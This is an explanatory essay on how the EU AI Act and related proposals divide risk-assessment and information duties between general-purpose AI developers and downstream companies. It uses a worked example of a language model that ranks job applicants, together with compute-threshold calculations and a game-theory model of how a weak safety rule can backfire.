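# Duties of general-purpose AI developers to assess foreseeable uses and inform downstream companies

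## How a general-purpose model reaches its final use

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract, write software or compare job applications. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, may sell access to thousands of businesses without choosing, or even knowing, what each will do with it.

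Laws and policy proposals place three duties on developers of general-purpose AI. The duty to assess requires a developer to examine the risks of the uses it permits or can foresee. The duty to inform requires it to tell its business customers how the model behaves, including where it fails. The duty to reassess requires it to examine the risks again after release through post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about the model's behaviour and effects. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on these duties, though it contains only parts of each.

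An information problem underlies all three. The developer knows the model and the downstream company knows how it will be used, but the risk depends on both.

### From the developer to the job applicant

In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a language model to a recruitment-software company. The company builds a product that ranks job applicants, and a bank buys the product to fill its vacancies. This example includes all the roles that matter here.

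| In the example | Role | Name in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Recruitment-software company | Integrator: builds another company's model into its own product | Downstream provider |
| Bank | Deployer: uses the finished product in its work | Deployer |
| Job applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

Integrators and deployers together are the downstream companies. Suppose the bank receives 400 applications for one post. The product combines each application with the job description and the recruitment company's instructions, then sends the text to the model, which returns a score. The product sorts the applicants by score, a recruiter at the bank reads the top 20 applications, and the other 380 applicants receive rejections.

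The developer has the training data, the results of its own tests and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It can retrain the model, make it refuse certain requests, forbid some uses in its terms, or withdraw a version. It does not see how the bank uses the scores or whom it hires. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to study the requests users send. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot see the requests sent to downloaded copies, and it loses most of its control over the model.

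The recruitment company writes the instructions, sets the scoring scale and decides what appears on the recruiter's screen. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset. It can test the finished product on sample applications, but most of what it knows about the model comes from the developer. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that companies that modify a model may know only partly how it was built and may damage its safeguards without knowing it. They cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened models' safety training. Their paper does not cover companies that use a model unmodified, but those companies know no more about how it was built.

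Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the deployer, here the bank, decides who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks. The bank can rewrite the job criteria, tell its recruiter to read 60 applications instead of 20, or stop using the product. It probably never sees the recruitment company's instructions, and it may not know whose model produced the scores.

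The applicant sees only the application and the rejection. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, argues that people cannot effectively challenge a decision unless they adequately understand the reasoning behind it, and that supply chains make this harder to understand. Few or no standards exist for explanations that span several companies. When several systems contribute to one output, it is unclear whether an explanation should cover all of them or only the last. The bank can tell the applicant that the score was low, and the recruitment company can produce its instructions, but neither may be able to explain why the model gave that score.

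The model might score an application slightly lower when it shows a career break. The difference might look negligible in the developer's tests, or the tests might contain no job applications. But among 400 applicants with similar scores, losing a point or two can move someone from 15th place to 40th, and the recruiter reads only the first 20. The model's scoring, the product's sorting and the bank's cut-off together cause the harm.

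*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses an AI system may be unaware of a risk like this one. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' work and appear only in use. These reasons call for different remedies, so better documents alone would not be enough. The three duties match the reasons fairly well. A duty to inform addresses secrecy, a duty to assess addresses the supplier's own ignorance, and a duty to reassess addresses risks that nobody could observe before the product was in use.

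Real supply chains are larger and more complex than the example. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear only rarely. These include chipmakers, investors and public bodies as well as integrators, and the map misses private deals. The paper describes resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain, while use and risk spread quickly at the bottom. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

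Numbers like these support both sides of the argument over who should carry the duties. A developer with 18,000 business customers cannot study each one as closely as the recruitment company can study the bank. But a flaw in the model can recur in every product that contains it, and if 18,000 customers each looked for that flaw separately, they would waste much effort and some would probably miss it.

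One company can also hold several roles. A developer that builds its own recruitment product is both developer and integrator. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), the obligations for models then continue to apply alongside those for the finished system.

### Why a single intended purpose matters so much

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, setting stricter rules where a technology can do more harm. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Most other uses face light requirements or none. The category depends mainly on the use, so the same software can fall under different rules when people use it for different purposes.

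To apply such a scheme, a regulator has to know what a product is for. The Act relies on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies, with its context and conditions, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (CEE Legal Matters) traces the notion to EU product safety law, where it suits products with one use. For example, a company might sell software only for finding tumours in chest X-rays of adults. From that purpose, the company can work out which patients to consider, which images to test on, which errors matter most and what to write in the instructions. An inspector can then check each of these against the stated purpose.

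The law also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A plausible example is a clinic that runs the X-ray software on children because it has no other tool available.

Much else in the law depends on a system's intended purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states' version of the Act, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, defines misuse as a departure from it, and treats a change of purpose as a substantial modification of the system. Without a purpose, there is no fixed answer to how accurate a system should be or what counts as misuse.

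A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a workable starting point for defining its purpose may be the permitted use, meaning any use that the developer's terms and usage policy allow, whether or not the developer planned for it. In the running example, the developer clearly permits recruitment, since it licensed the model to a recruitment-software company. If a broad description such as "a model for language tasks" counted as the purpose instead, it would include nothing high-risk, and the developer would escape the strict rules. If every possible use counted, the developer would have to meet the requirements for recruitment, credit, medicine and many other fields, on behalf of customers it has never met and with test data it does not have. The European Commission returned to the meaning of intended purpose in draft guidelines in 2026.

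### How the EU's answer changed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated finished systems according to their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament then had to agree on the text.

The Council first proposed exempting general-purpose systems from the Act. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from Slovenia's Council presidency, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, and placing one on the market triggered none of the Act's requirements. This was at least consistent, since rules based on a system's purpose cannot apply to a system without one. But the recruitment company would have been responsible for all of the compliance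 work, with no right to the information it needed from the developer.

France held the presidency next. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the French text of May 2022 deleted the Slovenian article and brought any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk one back into scope, subject to some of the obligations. The stated aim was to share responsibilities fairly along the value chain.

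The Council's December 2022 position built on this. General-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted those requirements to them. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do so. Developers would also have to give integrators the information they needed to comply themselves. To make the scheme work, the drafters redefined "intended purpose" for these developers to mean a possible high-risk use.

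The same text exempted a developer from all of these requirements if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was not valid if the developer had sufficient reason to believe that customers might misuse the system. A developer that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures against it.

The developer in our example could hardly have relied on this exemption after licensing its model to a company that ranks applicants. The case is harder to judge for a developer that sells access through a website to anyone with a credit card. It knows that some customers will screen job applications, but the text left open whether such general knowledge defeats good faith. The exemption also created a poor incentive. A developer that allowed a single high-risk use and tested carefully for it owed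 the full set of obligations, while one that excluded every such use on paper owed none, not even the duty to inform integrators.

The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) of 14 June dropped purpose as the trigger for duties and placed them on developers of "foundation models", a term that means much the same as general-purpose models. A developer had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not remove, and write documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies meet their own obligations. The duties applied however the developer distributed the model, including under an open-source licence, and did not exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses.

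Microsoft (2023) argued in its recommendations for the final negotiations that risks mostly depend on context and that a model's developer cannot reasonably foresee many of the specific uses, so the deployer should assess those uses. It asked the negotiators to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" with "identified risks".

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome, but Williams and colleagues also think it unlikely that developers can predict the risks of every modification that customers might make. However, if a developer answers only for risks it has identified, as the proposed wording would have it, it can reduce its obligations by looking for fewer risks. Teichmann gives disinformation, toxic content and help with writing malware as generic risks that a developer can still foresee, and the same reasoning extends to well-known categories of use. A developer can expect that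 somebody will use a language model to sort job applications without knowing which company will do it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "foreseeable" refers to particular customers and products or to kinds of use.

By November 2023 the negotiators were moving towards separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that contain them. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note preparing the last round of talks, proposed this split. It described the Council's and Parliament's approaches as aimed at different parts of the value chain but driven by the same concerns. A model in this sense is the trained component, while a system is a product that people can use, with an interface and any other software it needs.

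The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the split. The developer must document the model and give integrators enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. In the example, the recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must manage the risks of ranking applicants, prepare technical documentation and design the product for human oversight. The bank must follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

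Only developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to models of that class. The Act identifies these models partly by the amount of computing used in training. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025.

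The final Act requires considerably less of developers than Parliament's version would have. Parliament would have required every developer to look for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and unfair treatment of job applicants is an easy one to foresee. Under the final Act, a developer whose model falls outside the systemic-risk class has no general duty to assess how the model ranks people, even if it knows that customers use it for that. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the final text, identifies further loopholes in the treatment of non-commercial models, open-source models and models that downstream companies fine-tune. The recruitment company therefore has to do most of the work of finding the career-break penalty, using whatever information the developer has chosen, or is legally required, to write down.

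## Deciding which company carries which duty

How much help the recruitment company can expect from the developer depends on how the AI Act classifies the model. The classification depends on the computing power used in training, the licence, and whether another company has since changed the model. Under a separate rule about the finished product, a bank that only meant to use some software can become the provider of a high-risk system.

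Lawyers disagree about how to interpret many of these rules. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on them, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". In practice, companies rely heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

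### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company cannot easily check its model against that definition, so the guidelines add a numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure after estimating the training compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters each. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

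The compute threshold is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The developer becomes the model's provider when it first supplies the model in the EU, whether through an online interface, as a download or inside its own chatbot. If the developer supplies the model only outside the EU and a customer then sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer is still the provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the customer becomes the model's provider. A recruitment company that overlooks such an exclusion in a foreign licence could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

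Under Article 53, every provider must document the model for the authorities and for integrators, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act* reproduces Article 53 along with the neighbouring articles.

### The compute line for systemic risk

The extra duties for models with systemic risk include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

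For many large language models, a developer can estimate this from two figures. One is the number of parameters, P. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, D, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training compute is then roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

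Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The same model would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and at 20 trillion its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 15-trillion-token model could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if its reported total is 9 × 10^24. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The total must also include later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer then discards. More than 10^24 FLOP of this extra work would take the model over the threshold, so its developer has to keep counting after the main training run.

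A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so a developer may have to notify before training starts. The developer may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced models, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added to avoid the classification. Since the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, the argument should become easier to make for a model barely above the 10^25 threshold as the leading models improve.

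The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the number of business customers and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment six months or more after the decision.

### What an open licence changes

If the developer of the 15-trillion-token model publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, it no longer has to provide technical documentation to the authorities or an information package to integrators. Nor does it have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The 20-trillion-token model does not qualify for the exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk.

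Under the guidelines' strict interpretation of the conditions, anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The developer may not charge for the model, and it also fails this condition if it hosts the model only on its own site and shows paid advertising there. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations.

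The last condition restores part of the duty to inform. The recruitment company will have a public description of the model and can use the weights to run any tests it likes. But it has no right to the further information it would need to meet its own obligations.

Teichmann defends the lighter treatment on the grounds that the original developer can no longer control what people do with the weights once they are public. This is a good reason to excuse the developer from supervising use, but a weaker one to excuse it from documentation, since the developer chose to give up control and still knows more than anyone else about how it trained and tested the model.

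### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The recruitment company may want to fine-tune the model on past applications. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as the indicator, and set the threshold for the modification at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

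For the 20-trillion-token model, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed that, the recruitment company would have to train all 100 billion parameters on more than 6.7 trillion tokens. A more realistic project might use a million applications of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. That would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the original compute, so the company would remain the provider of a product built on another company's model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reaches the same conclusion about a company that lightly fine-tunes a model for a customer-service chatbot. It advises such companies to record why they fall below the threshold.

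This is the outcome the Commission wanted. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. According to the guidelines, few modifications may cross the limit today. A company that does cross it must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

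The rule produces an odd result when the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the limit then becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company fine-tuning the 15-trillion-token model would have a limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it knew the original figure, but a limit about 90 times lower if its supplier had not disclosed that figure and the company could not estimate it.

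A larger weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as section one noted, and training on a billion tokens of past hiring decisions could teach a model to mark down career breaks while using far less compute than the limit. The underlying legal test, whether there is a significant change in capabilities or risk, could in principle still cover an unusual case like this. Teichmann suggests more direct criteria, such as how much the model's behaviour has changed or whether the modifier is preparing it for a high-risk use.

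Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also notes that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications count together toward the limit, or who must update the model's documentation when a modification stays under it. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible for the documentation, although the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the developer what they have changed. It therefore advises developers to use contracts that require customers to report changes, allow audits, and compensate the developer for any fines caused by a customer's breach. A developer that wants the open-source exemption has less freedom to add such terms, because its licence must let people modify the model freely.

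### When a product becomes high-risk

The high-risk requirements apply to the finished system rather than the model, so the recruitment company must meet them whether or not it has modified the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

Article 25(1) can move a provider's obligations to a company further down the chain. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens if the company sells a third party's high-risk system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

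The bank could put its own name on the ranking product and offer it to its subsidiaries, or rebuild the scoring so heavily that the recruitment company's tests no longer apply. It could also repurpose a system, which is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose the bank has bought a general office assistant for drafting letters and summarising reports, and its personnel department sets the assistant up to rank the 400 applicants. The bank has then given the assistant a high-risk purpose, so it is now responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and other work that would otherwise have fallen to a specialist supplier.

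Article 25(2) requires the original supplier to cooperate with the new provider and hand over the necessary information, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the exemption in the Council's 2022 draft and creates a similar incentive. The assistant's supplier can avoid the duty to help by adding one sentence to its terms, while the bank that ignores the sentence has all of a provider's obligations and little of the information needed to meet them. One could fairly reply that the bank was warned and should have bought a product made for recruitment.

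### The dates, and the 2026 postponement

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules. The current dates come from the Commission's guidelines and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
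| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

The recruitment rules had been due to apply on 2 August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not create the same presumption.

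Legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only postponed its excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay also separates duties that were meant to work together. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer for failing to inform the recruitment company, but the recruitment company has no high-risk obligations under the Act until December 2027. It could use the developer's information to test its product in the meantime. Until those obligations apply, an applicant harmed by the ranking has to rely mainly on older law, such as the rules on discrimination and data protection.

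### What should trigger a developer's duties

Compute became the Act's main trigger largely because it is convenient. A developer can calculate it before training begins, then check the result against the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Better training methods get more capability from each operation. The guidelines also leave out some computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability and still fall below 10^25 operations.

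Measuring capability directly would fit the purpose of the rules better, and the Act's formal test for the systemic-risk class is about capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and according to a recital to the Act, a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after release. Developers and regulators would also have to agree on which tests count and replace them as models improved.

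Reach is a better guide to how many people a flaw could affect. The Act uses it as a supplement. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But reach becomes known only after release, and a developer cannot count people who run downloaded copies. Counting business customers can also understate how many people a model affects. A model with only 50 could rank most of a country's job applicants if those customers were the main recruitment firms.

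California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, reserves its fuller duties for developers that exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The revenue test spares companies that could not afford the work. But revenue does not measure danger, and a start-up with hardly any income can release a model that millions of people download.

For the job applicant, the most important trigger is how the model is used. The 15-trillion-token and 20-trillion-token models would probably rank applications about equally well, and either could penalize career breaks. Only the developer of the 20-trillion-token model must assess systemic risks, and even that assessment may not help the applicant. A recital lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks, but the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most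 advanced models, and much weaker models can treat applicants unfairly. The compute threshold makes more sense for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which grow with capability and which a regulator would want to know about before release. A duty to assess ordinary uses would need a different trigger, probably one that combined permitted uses with the number of people affected.

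### Who should carry the burden

A common starting point in the economics of law is to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a general-purpose model, who that is depends on the number of customers. Suppose it would cost the developer €200,000 to build a good test for career-break penalties, while each recruitment-software company could test its own product for €5,000. The two options would cost the same with 40 such customers. If there are fewer, the customers should do the testing, and if there are more, the developer should. With 100 customers, for example, separate tests would cost €500,000 in total.

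The company that can most easily fix a problem may also not be the one that can most easily test for it. Once someone has found the penalty, the recruitment company might remove employment dates from applications before sending them to the model, which could take an afternoon. The developer would have to retrain the model and check that retraining had not made something else worse. If the main problem is that the recruiter reads only 20 of 400 applications, only the bank can fix it. A rule that assigned the whole duty to one company would therefore make it responsible for at least one task that another company could do more easily.

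Software companies usually base their argument on what each company can know. The trade body BSA (2024), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the US AI Safety Institute that developers are generally in no position to know how other companies use AI systems. According to BSA, what a developer can see depends on how the model is distributed. A developer that hosts the model may see requests but not their context. If a software company stands between the developer and the final customers, the developer typically does not know who those customers are. When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer sees nothing, and with open weights it may not even know who the customer is. BSA concluded that deployers are better placed to monitor misuse.

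BSA is largely right about what companies can see, but it was discussing misuse after release, and its argument is much weaker for assessment before release. To test whether a model scores career breaks unfairly, a developer needs sample applications and knowledge that people use models for recruitment, but it does not need to know about the bank. BSA also accepts that developers can build in safeguards and adjust a model after release. Some of the limits on what companies can see come from contracts that the same companies write and could change, although customers' privacy is a good reason to keep some of those limits. BSA's members also include Workday and SAP, which sell software for managing staff, so moving duties to deployers would relieve integrators as well as developers.

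Microsoft argued in 2023 that specific uses should be left to deployers. This argument fits the bank's cut-off well but the model's scoring badly, because the bank can't inspect the model or compare it with what the developer's other customers see. A developer may well be unable to assess every use, but that is a separate question.

Williams and colleagues, at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, put more of the burden on developers. They consider three approaches to customers that modify models: regulating those customers directly, requiring the original developer to limit the risks of modification, or relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, because these companies are generally well resourced while modifiers are numerous, varied and often small. They would add direct duties for modifiers only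 where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that a developer held responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones. Their main concern is severe misuse, so their conclusion applies only partly to recruitment.

Teichmann would divide duties by four principles, giving more responsibility to a company that has more control over a system, can better foresee the harm, benefits more from the system or is more capable of acting. In our example, these principles support dividing duties along the chain, since each company controls a different part of the ranking and earns or saves money from it. The principles are less helpful when they conflict. For example, the developer of an open model may have the most expertise but almost no control, and the principles alone don't determine which should count for more.

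Bargaining power complicates all of these schemes because companies can use contracts to shift the costs that the law assigns them. A large developer could insist on all the contract terms Orrick suggests, and a small company that depends on the model would have little choice but to sign. Some of these terms are reasonable, since the developer needs to know about changes. But when one side writes the contract, the costs tend to fall on the weaker company, which may not be the one best able to prevent the harm.

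### How a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines these incentives with a mathematical model. In the model, a developer builds an AI and another company, here called the integrator, adapts it for one field. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.

The companies first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to safety level x. The integrator raises it to a final level y, which cannot be lower than x. Either may walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

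Developer: δ × r × y − c₀ × x²

Integrator: (1 − δ) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of final safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs of safety work for the developer and the integrator. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

The integrator moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without a floor, it adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its share of the added revenue, which happens at (1 − δ)r / 2c₁. The developer anticipates this and contributes δr / 2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. The table keeps the equal split and compares this outcome with four kinds of regulation.

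| Floor | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 on the integrator only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 on the integrator only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.4 on the integrator alone makes the product less safe than having no rule. The developer knows the integrator will reach 0.4 whatever happens. If the developer does no safety work, it spends nothing and receives half of 0.4, or 0.20. If it carries on as before, it earns 0.19. The developer therefore stops doing safety work, and the integrator does all of it for a much smaller profit. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer does better by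 carrying on as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak floor on the integrator alone backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. In their simulations, a wider range of floors is harmful when the developer has the bargaining power to take a larger share. They also find the effect in a version where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

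The rule in the last row leaves both companies better off. A simple promise would not achieve this, because if the developer went to 0.5 first, the integrator would earn most by stopping at 0.75, as in the row above, and the developer would end up with less than it started with. Floors on both companies make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that suitable small increases for both companies will raise both payoffs in any game of this form, and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

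The table also shows that a strict floor on the integrator alone achieves the same safety as floors on both. But it leaves the integrator no profit, and a real company in that position would probably leave the market. The model's argument for regulating both is therefore partly about keeping integrators in business.

The paper assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always enforces the floor. It also assumes that revenue rises with safety, so buyers must be able to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. The bank might pay for fewer bad hires, but the applicants bear much of the harm and pay nothing. The paper also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, whereas some flaws in a model may be impossible for any integrator to fix. Its proofs and simulations show how a rule could backfire, but it has no data from real companies to show how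 often that happens.

For a developer below the 10^25 threshold, the AI Act looks something like the integrator-only case. The recruitment company has to make its product meet safety requirements, while the developer mainly has to supply information. Whether this would reduce safety depends on how demanding the high-risk rules turn out to be. If they require more than recruitment companies and their suppliers would have done anyway, the model predicts safer products and lower profits for the integrators. If they require slightly less, it predicts that developers will leave more of the safety work to their customers.

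## Listing permitted, excluded and foreseeable uses

A developer that must assess its model, or inform customers about it, first has to decide which uses to cover. If its list leaves out recruitment, its tests will probably contain no job applications, and its documentation will not mention how the model scores applicants. The developer cannot list everything a language model could do, so it has to choose which uses to include, how finely to divide them, and how to treat those it has forbidden.

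### Four kinds of use

Suppose the developer's terms let customers use the model to rank job applicants, provided that a person reads each application before the employer rejects it. The terms also forbid customers from using the model in the safety systems of power stations.

| Kind of use | Meaning | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The provider specifies it in instructions, sales material or technical documentation | Ranking applicants, which the recruitment company advertises as its product's purpose |
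| Permitted | The terms allow it, planned or not | Ranking applicants, as seen by the developer of the underlying model |
| Excluded | The terms forbid it | Running a power station's safety systems |
| Foreseeable but forbidden | The terms forbid it, but the developer can expect it anyway | Rejecting applicants whose applications nobody has read |

The bank already breaks these terms, because its recruiter reads only 20 applications but sends answers to 400 people. The developer could have predicted this, since employers buy ranking products largely to avoid reading every application.

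The developer's work depends on the kind of use. For a permitted use, it needs to find out how well the model performs and tell customers. For an excluded use that it can foresee, it needs to check whether its safeguards work, assess how much harm would follow if they failed, and find out whether customers are ignoring the exclusion. An excluded use that no customer is likely to attempt needs little more than a note of the reason. Once the developer has the list, it can rank the entries by risk.

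Foreseeability is a matter of degree, so the developer should record its evidence for each listed use. An earlier incident, a competing product on sale or a request in the developer's logs is better evidence than a guess.

### When a general description counts as a high-risk purpose

The AI Act relies on providers to state a system's intended purpose, which gives them a reason to describe it vaguely. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would limit the benefit of doing so.

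Under paragraph 12, the intended purpose of a system with many purposes depends on its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation, taken together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system counts as high-risk. The draft applies this especially to uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given the system's abilities. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

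The rule could change the outcome for the bank that set up a general office assistant to rank applicants. If the supplier had advertised the assistant for every department and excluded no uses, it would have been high-risk under paragraph 12 from the day it went on sale. The bank would then not become its provider merely by repurposing it, because that part of Article 25(1) applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. The supplier would be responsible for the risk management and technical documentation instead.

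Paragraph 12 covers systems but not models on their own. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer that only licenses its model to the recruitment company, even if the licence excludes no uses. If the developer also sells a chatbot that runs on the model, paragraph 12 applies to the chatbot because it is a system.

The recruitment product is easy to classify as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a "top 5", which it considers high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking. Another example is a background-check tool that flags unexplained employment gaps, which is similar to the career-break penalty.

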